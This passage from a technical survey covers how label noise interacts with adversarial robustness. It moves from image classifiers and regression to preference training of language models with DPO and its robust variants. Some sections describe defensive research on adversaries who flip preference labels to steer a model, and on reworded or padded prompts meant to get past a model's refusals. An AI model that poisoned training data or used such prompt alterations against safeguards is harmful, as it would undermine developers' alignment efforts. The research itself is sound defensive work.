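Paleka and Sanyal found that label errors made by people raised a network's error under attack less than uniform noise did. They trained ResNet-34 networks to interpolation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human labels, about 9% and 40% of which were wrong, and compared them with networks trained on the original labels and on labels with the same rate of uniform noise. The result held on both datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the network trained on human labels was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

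Their explanation is that people mislabel unusual images, which have few neighbours for an attacker to start from. They checked this with a memorisation score, which measures how much worse a model does on an example when that example is left out of training. The mislabelled CIFAR-10 images had higher scores than average, as expected for unusual images.

For example, suppose ten large groups contain half of all inputs and 1,000 small groups contain the other half. An attacker can move an input anywhere within its group but not out of it. There are 100 training examples, and 20% of their labels are wrong.

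- If the errors are uniform, each large group has a 63% chance of containing one, and the attacker succeeds on about 32% of inputs.
- If all the errors fall in the small groups, at a rate of 40%, each small group has a 2% chance of containing one, and the attacker succeeds on about 1%.

The protection weakens with more data. At 10,000 examples, the same concentrated noise exposes about 43% of inputs, because most small groups now also contain a wrong label.

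An adversary who chooses which labels to flip can raise clean risk far more than random flips do, but the gap is much smaller for the adversarial risk of interpolating classifiers. Paleka and Sanyal prove that uniform noise causes at least half the adversarial risk of the worst poisoning at the same rate, provided that the poisoning risk is substantial. Their comparison gives the uniform case twice the attack radius and a training set that is larger by a logarithmic factor. With enough samples, random flips land in every well-populated region, so choosing where to place them mainly reduces the number of samples needed.

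### Noisy responses in regression

Interpolation also harms robustness when the labels are quantities. Peng and Yang (2026) study this in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, using the setting of their earlier work, where an attacker moves each new input by up to r. They show that an interpolating estimator can match the best possible rate of error without an attack, but that under attack the error includes a term no interpolating estimator can avoid.

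For one feature and a function of limited slope, the best worst-case error of an interpolating estimator is, up to constants,

r² + n^(−2/3) + nr,

as long as nr is small. The first two terms are the ones that apply to every method. The third is the expected number of training inputs within the attacker's reach, again up to a constant, and at each of them the estimate is off by the full noise. Ignoring constants, an attack on an estimator trained on 1,000 examples used to matter only above r = 0.1. For an interpolating estimator it matters above n^(−5/3), or 0.00001.

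When many training inputs are within reach, the attacker can pick the one with the largest noise. The largest noise value grows with the amount of data, so the error under attack grows too, without limit. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. A model can avoid it only if its errors on the training responses grow like √(ln n), which is about the size of the largest noise values.

They also simulated the effect with 80 training examples of the function x³ − x between −2 and 2, with noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

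| Method | Fit to the noisy responses | No attack | Attack of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Smooths them | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Local polynomial, altered at the training inputs | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer network with the smallest weights | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

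The two estimators in the first rows differ only at 80 isolated points, so no test on unaltered inputs could tell them apart, yet under attack one has three times the error of the other. The network's results varied widely between repetitions, and it performed poorly even without an attack.

For a given attack size, the problem is less severe with more features because the training inputs are further apart. The attack size at which the error stops shrinking with more data is about n^(−1/d), which for 1,000 examples is 0.001 with one feature and 0.5 with ten. This is the regression counterpart of the exploding covering number, and it also leaves open why networks on high-dimensional images are so vulnerable.

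### How wrong labels damage adversarial training

Adversarial training amplifies the effect of wrong labels. Suppose the model in the running example has learned roughly the right rule, with score 10x. For the correct pair (0.37, +1), the attack moves the input to 0.27 and raises the logistic loss by about 0.04. For the wrong pair (0.37, −1), it moves the input to 0.47, where the score favors +1 even more strongly, and raises the loss by about 0.98. Training then pushes the model to predict −1 at 0.47, which is more clearly positive than the recorded input.

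*FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) describes this contradiction in detecting abnormal events in surveillance video. Annotators mark only whole videos as normal or abnormal, so a first model guesses labels for short chunks of the abnormal videos, and adversarial training then uses those guesses. If the first model labels a real anomaly "normal", the attack makes the chunk look more anomalous, and the model being trained must still call it normal.

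One test changes the guessed labels but not the videos. The first model scores each chunk of video, and chunks above a threshold count as abnormal. The table shows the chance that the final model scored an abnormal frame higher than a normal one in the abnormal test videos of the ShanghaiTech dataset. Guessing gives 50%.

| Threshold | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65.6% | 21.7% |
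| 0.4 | 63.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 62.3% | 61.9% |
| 0.6 | 60.5% | 53.6% |
| 0.7 | 59.6% | 23.4% |

Nafez and colleagues attribute the collapse at both ends to labelling errors that adversarial training magnifies. Without an attack, the threshold makes little difference, and the one that gives the worst robustness even ranks frames best. Over all test videos, the score under attack stayed between 87% and 89%, so the damage is confined to the abnormal videos, the only ones with guessed labels. Adding synthetic anomalies with exact labels also helped. On another dataset, UCF-Crime, it raised the score under attack for abnormal videos from 15.4% to 53.4%, though the extra training data may account for some of the gain.

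A test by Lee and Chung complicates the answer by separating wrong labels from images that are merely too hard. They took the CIFAR-10 training images that every one of their medium-sized networks had failed to learn robustly, shuffled the labels among them, and ran adversarial training again. The network reached nearly 100% accuracy under attack on these images with their shuffled labels, and its robust accuracy on test images rose and then fell as it had with the correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of images that all the networks had learned, robust test accuracy was much worse.

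A network can memorise wrong labels if adversarial training runs long enough, as the MNIST count also suggested. But robust overfitting can happen without wrong labels, because a correct label on an image that the network can't learn robustly does about as much harm as a random one. Cleaning the labels would therefore remove only part of the problem.

### When flipped labels help

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found a case in which wrong labels lower the adversarial risk. They trained linear classifiers adversarially on 1,000 simulated examples with 8,000 features, only one of which determines the label. The attacks in training couldn't change the true label, so the perturbations themselves created no mismatched labels.

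Training without a penalty on the weights produced robust overfitting even with perfect labels. Long training ends at the classifier that maximizes the smallest margin under attack on any training example. With so many features, the classifier does this by putting small weights on thousands of irrelevant ones. Together, these weights make it easier to attack, because an attack lowers the margin in proportion to the sum of the absolute weights. A penalty on the squared weights stops training short of that solution and, in these simulations, puts more weight on the relevant feature.

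Flipping enough training labels can lower a linear classifier's adversarial risk. Beyond some share of flips, no linear classifier can fit all the examples under attack, so training can't reach the harmful solution that does. The natural alternative would be to keep the labels clean and use a well-chosen penalty. At every noise level Donhauser and colleagues tried, the best penalty beat training without one, and they explicitly advise against adding label noise for robustness.

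This result is compatible with the covering argument, because the flipped labels help only where the model fails to fit them. In the two-image experiment of Sanyal and colleagues, error under attack was likewise low when the network couldn't memorise the flipped labels and high when it could.

### Clean accuracy as evidence of robustness

Ordinary test error is a poor guide to which side of that divide a model is on. Lee and Chung tracked the CIFAR-10 test images that an adversarially trained network classified correctly under attack at its best point in training but not at the end. These made up 10.2% of the test set with standard adversarial training and 7.3% with TRADES, a common variant. The final networks still classified more than 95% of these images correctly without an attack, but almost none at the full attack size of 8/255. Low clean risk after training on noisy labels is therefore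 not evidence of low adversarial risk, and anyone who expects attacks has to measure error under attack separately.

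## Can one training procedure handle both problems?

One training procedure can provably handle both problems for linear classifiers whose training labels flip at random. For neural networks, the evidence is experimental and weaker than the claims made for some of the methods. In both cases, the goal is to learn from data with some wrong labels and still achieve low adversarial risk on the true labels.

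### Linear classifiers with random flips

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) studies classifiers that predict the sign of w·x. A halfspace is the region on one side of the boundary w·x = 0. An attacker with limit ε can lower the margin y(w·x) by at most ε‖w‖\*. If we scale the weights so that ‖w‖\* = 1, which changes no prediction, the attacker succeeds exactly when the margin is at most ε, so the adversarial risk is the share of cases with a margin of at most ε. Training then no longer requires a search over inputs, and a change to the loss can solve the remaining problem of label noise.

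For a recorded margin m, the loss is

φ(m) = (1 − a)·(1 − m/ε) if m ≤ ε, and a·(1 − m/ε) if m > ε,

where a is a number between 0 and 1/2. With a = 0 this is the hinge loss with its corner moved to ε. The hinge loss works on clean labels, but a flipped label turns a true margin m into −m and costs 1 + m/ε, so the most clearly correct predictions cost the most. A positive a offsets this by giving correct labels a credit that grows with the margin. For a true margin above ε, one more unit of margin changes the expected loss by

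[ η(1 − a) − (1 − η)a ] / ε = (η − a)/ε.

At a = η the charges and credits cancel. The expected loss on noisy labels is then flat above ε and rises below it, just as the hinge loss does on clean labels. Montasser and colleagues set a slightly above η, at

a = (η + τε/2) / (1 + τε),

where τ is the extra error the analyst will accept. For η = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, a is about 0.2015. The loss is convex, so a standard gradient method finds its minimum.

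The proof needs three conditions. First, every input has length at most 1 in the norm that limits the attacker. Second, some linear classifier has a true margin above ε on every input, so it would classify every input correctly even under attack. Third, every label flips independently at the same rate η < 1/2, and the analyst must know η to set a. The running example fails the second condition because some inputs lie within 0.1 of zero.

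Under these conditions, the learned classifier disagrees with at most a share η + τ of the recorded labels when an attacker moves inputs by up to ε/2. The proof also bounds the error rate on true labels by τ/(1 − η), which is 6.25% in the example above. The same argument works if ε/2 is replaced with cε for any fixed c below one.

The running time is polynomial in the number of features, 1/τ, 1/ε and 1/(1 − 2η), and the number of examples grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². Raising the noise rate from 20% to 40% therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by nine, as it does without an attacker. Raising it from 20% to 49% multiplies the number by 900.

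The proof fails if the flip rate varies with the input. Suppose a = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, but one group's labels flip at a rate of 0.4. For that group, each extra unit of margin beyond ε raises the expected loss by 0.2/0.1 = 2. Training can lower the loss by pulling the group towards the boundary, and because all inputs share one set of weights, the boundary moves for other inputs too. Setting a to the highest flip rate doesn't help, because the expected loss on cleaner inputs then falls without limit as their margins grow. Training may therefore raise the loss on inputs near the boundary in order to push distant ones further away.

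Arbitrary label errors also make the problem computationally hard. Montasser and colleagues cite results showing that, with such errors, finding a linear classifier even slightly better than guessing is intractable, even without an attacker. For attacks of limited Euclidean length, the computation needed to find a good linear classifier grows exponentially in 1/ε. In 2020 they listed Massart noise, where flip rates vary but are bounded, as an open question.

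### A different stance for each kind of error

For neural networks, the timing argument suggests a mixed objective that is pessimistic about inputs, which someone may alter later, and neutral or optimistic about labels, which may already be wrong. Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, provide a common description for such mixtures. A robust method makes three choices:

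- **Reference distribution:** the training data as they are, or a smoothed version. Adding random noise to the inputs is one way to smooth them. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of pairs of examples and their labels, is another.
- **Ambiguity set:** the distributions near the reference that the method considers.
- **Disambiguation principle:** the rule for turning that set into one objective, such as the worst case or the best case.

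The rule can differ for inputs, labels and whole examples. For labels, let the set contain every label distribution that gives the recorded label a probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose α = 0.1 and a binary classifier gives the recorded label a probability of 95%. The optimistic rule, called label relaxation, picks the distribution in the set closest to the prediction. Here that is the prediction itself, so the loss is 0. Label smoothing, a neutral rule, spreads α evenly over the two labels and gives a loss of 0.20. The pessimistic rule moves all of α to the other label and gives a loss of 0.35. Plain cross-entropy gives 0.05.

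For whole examples, Hanselle and colleagues use tilting, which puts exponentially more weight on high losses (the pessimistic version) or on low ones (the optimistic version). If two examples have losses of 0 and 2, their ordinary average is 1. With a moderate tilt, the pessimistic version gives 1.43 and the optimistic version gives 0.57.

Combining techniques does not always add anything. In least-squares regression, Mixup leaves the best coefficients unchanged, and adding it to random input noise has the same effect as using more input noise. Label smoothing and input noise have different effects, and no amount of either alone reproduces the two together. For example, with two uncorrelated inputs of variances 1 and 0.25, input noise of variance 0.25 multiplies the coefficients by 0.8 and 0.5, whereas smoothing with α = 0.1 multiplies both by 0.9. Hanselle and colleagues also show that these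 equivalences can fail for other losses and models.

They tested the techniques on two tasks. For CIFAR-10-C, they trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and tested it on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog. For HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of chatbot responses, they trained on conversations about helpfulness and tested on conversations about harmlessness. The table shows error rates. They chose settings using validation data that resembled the training data, data with other kinds of corruption, or held-out data with the same shift as the test data.

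| Method | CIFAR-10-C: clean validation | CIFAR-10-C: other corruptions | CIFAR-10-C: same shift | HH-RLHF: training-type validation | HH-RLHF: same shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.1% | 25.1% | 25.1% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| Random input noise | 25.0% | 22.4% | 20.9% | 38.8% | 38.6% |
| Mixup | 23.0% | 22.1% | 21.8% | 46.1% | 40.0% |
| Small attacks in training | 19.5% | 16.7% | 14.2% | 40.1% | 39.6% |
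| Tilting | 26.0% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 49.2% | 49.2% |
| Label smoothing | 25.8% | 25.3% | 24.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Single method chosen by validation | 24.4% | 16.7% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 38.6% |
| Combination chosen by validation | 24.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% | 47.4% | 32.1% |

Combinations beat the chosen single method in every column, but the gains were large only when the validation data were already shifted. When the validation data resembled the training data, both did far worse than a suitable single method fixed in advance. Small attacks alone gave 19.5% error on CIFAR-10-C, against 24.0% for the chosen combination, and random input noise gave 38.8% on HH-RLHF, against 47.4%. Accuracy on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to which protection a model will need.

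These tables don't test the mixed objective on the problem it was meant for, because the researchers didn't deliberately corrupt labels or attack the finished model in either experiment. The shifts they tested were image corruptions and a change of topic. Their pilot study with 25% wrong labels mainly shows why the baseline's training length matters. Mixup beat ordinary training by 1.8 points after 60 epochs and by 7.2 after 180, but by only 1.9 when validation data determined the length of each run. Most of the 7.2-point gain came from letting the ordinary network train too long.

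### Reweighting suspected errors

Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, do combine deliberately wrong labels with attacks. Their objective lets training change the weights of the examples, at a price:

min over θ, min over weights p, of Σ pᵢℓᵢ + γ·TV(p, uniform),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, TV is the total variation distance and γ is the price. For a fixed model the best weights are easy to find. Moving weight from example i to the example with the lowest loss saves ℓᵢ − ℓ_min per unit and costs γ. It therefore pays to drop exactly those examples whose loss exceeds the lowest one by more than γ. If the lowest loss is near zero and γ = 2, training drops an example once the model gives its recorded label a probability below about 13.5%. An analyst who has an estimate of the noise rate can instead set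 γ to drop that share of the data.

Training alternates between updating the model and moving the weights part of the way towards these best values. On CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels wrong and no attack, this raised accuracy from 81.9% to 88.5% with cross-entropy and from 86.3% to 90.0% with squared error. With squared error, accuracy still reached 89.4% when the estimate of the noise rate was five points too high. With mean absolute error, the method lowered average accuracy from 88.3% to 83.0%, though results varied widely between runs.

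The adversarial version perturbs every training image by one gradient step before computing its loss. Chen and colleagues tested it on MNIST with 0% to 30% of labels wrong and test attacks of size up to 1.0, the size they used in training. The table compares its accuracy with that of the same adversarial training without reweighting.

| Size of test attack | 0% wrong: plain | 0% wrong: reweighted | 20% wrong: plain | 20% wrong: reweighted | 30% wrong: plain | 30% wrong: reweighted |
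|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 96% | 58% | 96% | 26% | 86% |
| 0.10 | 95% | 93% | 61% | 93% | 20% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 90% | 84% | 90% | 74% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 91% | 88% | 90% | 88% | 97% | 80% |
| 1.00 | 86% | 83% | 88% | 83% | 98% | 77% |

Reweighting lowers accuracy by one to three points when all labels are right and raises accuracy on unaltered images a great deal when many are wrong. The test attack is too weak to measure robustness, as the plain-training results at 20% and 30% label noise show. At 30%, accuracy is 26% without an attack and 98% under the strongest one. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack would be at most 26%. The network probably learned to recognise the perturbation itself, which depends on the label. The reweighted model's accuracy falls as the perturbation grows, but the 77% in the bottom row is still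 only an upper limit on its accuracy against a stronger attacker.

### Outlier-robust adversarial training

*Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses stronger attacks. Its method, ORAT, finds a high-loss input near each of the n training examples, ranks these losses from largest to smallest, and averages those ranked m + 1 to k. Dropping the m largest losses is meant to remove mislabelled examples, and dropping the n − k smallest gives the remaining hard examples more weight. The objective is thus pessimistic about inputs, optimistic about the highest losses and somewhat pessimistic about the rest.

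They flipped 10% to 40% of the training labels in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, either evenly across classes or between particular classes. They tested with one-step and 20-step gradient attacks and another standard attack, and added AutoAttack at 20% noise. The table shows accuracy at 20% noise, with labels flipped evenly and attacks that change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10: no attack | CIFAR-10: 20 steps | CIFAR-10: AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: no attack | CIFAR-100: 20 steps | CIFAR-100: AutoAttack |
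|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.3% | 12.8% | 10.4% | 26.2% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial | 57.0% | 25.5% | 23.1% | 26.8% | 11.9% | 9.9% |
| ORAT | 54.4% | 27.8% | 23.4% | 32.8% | 15.5% | 12.2% |

On CIFAR-10, ORAT's lead over adversarial training shrinks from 2.2 points under the gradient attack to 0.3 under AutoAttack, and it loses 2.6 points on unaltered images. ORAT has two extra settings, m and k, which Hu and colleagues chose by grid search, so 0.3 points is little evidence of an advantage. The results for CIFAR-100 are better, with gains on both unaltered and attacked images, and ORAT also leads under AutoAttack on MNIST.

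Neither method undoes most of the damage from wrong labels. With clean labels, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached 85.5% accuracy on unaltered images and 33.3% under the 20-step attack.

Hu and colleagues also tried removing high-loss examples before training adversarially on the rest. On CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise and attacks of size 2/255, this gave 19.6% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 20.3% for adversarial training on all the data and 22.3% for ORAT. If the early model is wrong about an example, removing it permanently prevents later training from correcting the mistake.

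"Outlier Robust Adversarial Training" proves that minimising the ORAT loss leads to the lowest adversarial risk as data accumulate, but the theorem requires a classifier with zero adversarial risk, and none exists when labels flip at random. The theorem therefore shows that ORAT does no harm in an ideal case, while the evidence that it helps with noisy labels comes from the experiments.

### One loss for both

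Jana and Ghosh make the strongest claim for a single objective. Their method, rSDNet, replaces cross-entropy with a loss from a family called S-divergences, which has two settings, β and λ. With λ = 0 and p_y as the probability of the recorded label, the loss is, up to a constant,

Σ pⱼ^(1+β) − (1 + 1/β)·p_y^β,

where the sum runs over all classes j. As β approaches zero this becomes cross-entropy, and at β = 1 it is squared error. Larger values of β make the loss less sensitive to wrong labels but use correct ones less efficiently.

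At β = 1/2 with two classes, the loss ranges from 0 to 3, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit. When the model gives the recorded label a probability of 50%, the gradients of the two losses with respect to the score are about the same size. At 1%, the gradient is 0.99 for cross-entropy and 0.16 for the new loss, so an example that contradicts a confident model has about a sixth of the effect it would have under cross-entropy.

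Jana and Ghosh report that rSDNet improved robustness to both label corruption and adversarial attacks on three benchmark image datasets, while keeping competitive accuracy on clean data. It also avoids the computationally intensive search for adversarial inputs that adversarial training requires.

The loss can't guarantee safety from attacks, though, because it depends only on the model's predictions at the recorded inputs. At β = 1/2, the average losses of the true rule and the easily attacked classifier with ten reversed intervals differ by at most 0.003, which is too little to tell them apart reliably on a modest sample.

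The theory for rSDNet has the same limit. Its guarantees cover uniform label noise and infinitesimal contamination of the inputs (a vanishingly small share of bad training data), but not attacks on the trained model.

A label-robust loss can still reduce adversarial risk indirectly by discouraging the model from memorising wrong labels. This could explain gains in adversarial robustness when labels are noisy, but it does not protect against errors with other causes.

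Checking such gains calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence. A bounded loss is nearly flat where the model is confident, so an attack that follows its gradient may stall. A fair test should therefore also attack the class scores directly. Of the two methods that combine adversarial training with noisy labels, only ORAT was tested against AutoAttack, which is strong but not tailored to it. The label errors in the tests of ORAT and of reweighting weren't adaptive either, since they fell at random within each class. An adversary who knew that training drops high-loss examples could flip every label in one small group, so that the wrong labels agreed with one another and no longer stood out.

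### Hard examples and wrong labels

Both ORAT and Rockafellian relaxation treat a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, but an unusual input with a correct label also has a high loss. In the MNIST experiment with 20% noise, Chen and colleagues found that 9,286 of the 9,600 mislabelled images and 1,151 of the 38,400 correctly labelled ones ended up with little or no weight. About one in nine of the suppressed images was therefore correctly labelled, even though most MNIST digits are easy to classify.

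This can go wrong in the running example. Suppose the true label is also −1 for inputs between 0.5 and 0.6, a group that makes up 5% of all cases, and labels flip at a rate of 20%. A model that has learned only the main rule, with score 10x, contradicts 23% of the recorded labels. Of these, 19 points are flips outside the group and 4 points are correct labels inside it. The correct pair (0.55, −1) has the same loss under attack as it would if its label were an error. If training drops the 20% of examples with the largest losses under attack, it removes every correctly labeled example in the group and leaves only the flipped ones, all labeled +1, so the model never learns the exception.

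Adversarial training makes this more likely. To be safe on the whole group against an attacker with a limit of 0.1, a classifier must predict −1 from 0.4 to 0.7. That would protect 5% of inputs and expose 20%, the positives between 0.3 and 0.5 and between 0.6 and 0.8. The min-max objective is therefore lower when the classifier ignores the group, even when every label is right, so the group's examples keep a high loss and continue to look like label errors.

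Hanselle and colleagues fix a pessimistic stance on inputs and a neutral or optimistic one on labels. They use validation data to choose the stance on whole examples, because a high-loss example may be mislabelled or just rare. On CIFAR-10, with clean labels, this led them to choose the pessimistic stance in all 16 combinations that included tilting. On the human choices in HH-RLHF, it mostly led them to choose the optimistic one.

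Collecting more labels can help determine whether a suspicious label is correct when the loss can't. In the running example, 4 in 23 of the suspicious labels are correct, or about 17%. If an independent annotator with the same error rate gives the same label, the chance that it is correct rises to 46%, and after a third matching label to 77%. This works only if the annotators' mistakes are independent. If they all find the same inputs confusing, extra labels will repeat the error.

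## How does the distinction apply to human preference data?

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons, in which an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and records which answer is better. Each comparison is a binary classification example. The input is the prompt with its two answers, and the label is the annotator's choice. If the annotator records the worse answer as better, the label is flipped. Problems with the input arise after release, when users write prompts unlike those in the training data or deliberately reword a request to get the model to answer it.

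### From comparisons to a loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each answer a hidden reward r. An annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model to produce answers with high reward while staying close to a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

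Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. If π is the best language model for a given reward and π_ref is the reference model, the reward of an answer equals β·ln(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. That term cancels in a comparison, so the model's margin for A over B is

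d = β·[ ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)) ].

The loss is the logistic loss from earlier sections, ln(1 + e^(−d)) if the annotator chose A and ln(1 + e^d) if the annotator chose B. Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of A by 6 and lowered that of B by 4. Then d = 1, the model's predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 73%, and the loss is 0.31 if the recorded choice is A and 1.31 if it is B.

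### Correcting for random flips

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the general correction for label noise to this loss. (Natarajan was also an author of the 2013 correction.) If every comparison flips with probability η, their robust DPO loss for a recorded preference for A is

[ (1 − η)·L(A over B) − η·L(B over A) ] / (1 − 2η),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss.

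With d = 1 and η = 0.2, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313)/0.6 = −0.02 when the recorded label is A and (0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313)/0.6 = 1.65 when it is B. If the true preference is for A, the expected corrected loss over random label flips is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 ≈ 0.31, the same as the loss on the true label.

The correction makes training push harder on every comparison, including the flipped ones. Ordinary DPO pushes d towards the recorded answer with strength σ(−d), which is 0.27 for a recorded A and 0.73 for a recorded B. The correction adds η/(1 − 2η) = 0.33 to both. The average push is then 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 1.06 ≈ 0.27 towards A, the same as with clean labels. But the extra 0.33 stays constant however well the model already fits a comparison, so the model can keep lowering the corrected loss by memorising the flips.

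Chowdhury and colleagues tested the loss on film reviews. They trained gpt2-large, a small language model, to write positive reviews from 10,000 comparisons, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They then flipped 40% of the preferences. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO averaged a reward of 0.99 with clean labels and 0.88 with the flipped ones. With the same flips, robust DPO reached 0.99 and conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, reached 0.83. They had kept only pairs whose rewards clearly differed, so every comparison had a definite right answer.

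Noise multiplies the number of comparisons their theory requires by the usual factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², or about six at a flip rate η of 30%. In practice, they suggest choosing η by cross-validation.

### Reweighting the comparisons

Other methods need no flip rate and instead change how much each comparison counts. Two of them have similar names and opposite effects.

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces KLDPO, which guards against the worst reweighting within a limited distance of the data. This is the pessimistic form of tilting, and it gives a comparison with loss ℓ a weight proportional to e^(ℓ/τ), where τ is a chosen setting. Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), uses the optimistic form, a min-min objective. It uses the reweighting that makes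 the recorded preferences most likely, so the weight is proportional to e^(−ℓ/β′), although the paper also describes the method as a defence against the worst case.

Wu and colleagues give an example with two comparisons, a correctly labeled one with a loss of 0.1 and a flipped one with a loss of 1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the correct comparison gets a weight of about 2 and the flipped one about 0. KLDPO with τ = 0.1 would reverse these weights, so it would train almost entirely on the flipped label.

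At Dr. DPO's default, β′ = 1, the loss is minus the logarithm of the average probability that the model gives to the recorded choices in the dataset, since e^(−ℓ) is the probability for each choice. Minimising this loss is the same as minimising the mean absolute error, which is a symmetric loss. This explains how Dr. DPO can resist random flips without an estimate of their rate.

KLDPO, by contrast, was built by Xu and colleagues for users whose preferences differ from the annotators'. In one test, they trained on preferences that mostly rewarded fearful text and evaluated on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training preferences but got worse as the evaluation shifted toward anger, while the robust versions stayed stable.

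*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prompts and answers fixed and lets an adversary change only the preference probabilities. If a share q of annotators prefers A, the adversary may pick any probability within √(ρq(1 − q)) of q. The worst case adds √(ρq(1 − q))·|d| to the DPO loss. This penalises confidence most when annotators are evenly split. With a single yes-or-no label per comparison, q is 0 or 1 and the penalty is zero, so the method gives no protection unless the developer smooths the labels first.

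### Experiments with flipped preferences

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The experiments used 19,852 comparisons from the UltraFeedback dataset, with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped at random. The table shows how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels. A score of 50% means the two models did equally well, and each figure averages three runs.

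| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO, given the true rate | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Conservative DPO, given the true rate | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Robust DPO recovered only part of the lost performance, even though it was given the exact flip rate. According to its theory, it needs more comparisons as the flip rate rises, but the number stayed the same here.

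RW-DPO (Luo and colleagues) gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1 and estimates the weights together with the model. A weight of 1 means ordinary training, 1/2 gives the comparison no influence, and 0 trains on the reversed label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the model's own margin to treat each comparison as a mixture of correct, flipped and tied cases.

Finding the flipped labels doesn't seem to explain all of these gains. Under RW-DPO, 26% to 51% of the total correction fell on flipped comparisons, about twice the share expected by chance. Under PLC-DPO, the share equalled the flip rate, which is what random corrections would give, yet the win rates were just as high. Luo and colleagues calculated PLC-DPO's corrections from the finished model, and the corrections may have been more accurate earlier in training. Both methods also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any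 labels.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can detect flipped labels. If flipped and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability of error from a single annotation is at least 1/(1 + e^|d|), where d is the true margin. The bound is 27% at d = 1 and 5% at d = 3. The limit exists because, under the Bradley–Terry model, an accurate annotator facing a margin of 1 still picks the less popular answer 27% of the time, and one label isn't enough to distinguish that choice from a flip.

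Results for the same method can vary a lot between studies. Wu and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF and flipped up to 40% of the preferences. At 40%, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of test comparisons correctly, against 57.1% for robust DPO and 55.2% for DPO. Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that Dr. DPO's win rate against clean-label DPO fell from 51% with 5% of preferences flipped to 34% with 30% flipped, while PLC-DPO's fell only from 67% to 62%. Those win rates come from single runs on 80 prompts, so each has a standard error of more than five points.

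Random flips are the easiest kind of label noise to handle. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip probability depend on the example, such as on answer length. It finds that DPO deteriorates fastest, robust and conservative DPO hold up moderately well, and a method that also learns a model of the flip probability does best. *CompassDPO* (2026) measures win rates and attack success rates on safety data, and finds that all methods get worse as random flips rise from 0% to 30%. Wrong preference labels can therefore also weaken a model's resistance to harmful prompts.

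In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider an adversary who chooses which labels to flip to steer the model towards a particular behaviour. Suppose the margin is linear, d = θ·φ, where φ is the difference between the features of the two answers. The gradient of the loss is −σ(−d)φ when A is recorded as preferred and σ(d)φ when B is. Because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1, a flip changes the gradient by exactly φ, whatever the model has learned. The adversary therefore gains most from flipping comparisons with large φ. Yang and colleagues remove or downweight the K comparisons with the greatest potential impact, and bound the damage from any K flips. This introduces bias, because some of those comparisons are correct.

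### Altered prompts

Adversarial training extends to language models, but text has no pixels to change slightly. The developer has to choose which changes to a prompt count as permitted, such as paraphrases, translations, an invented story around the request, a string of odd characters at the end, or small shifts in the numbers that represent the words inside the model. The objective is then

min over θ, average over prompts x, of max over permitted x′ of ℓ(θ; x′, y),

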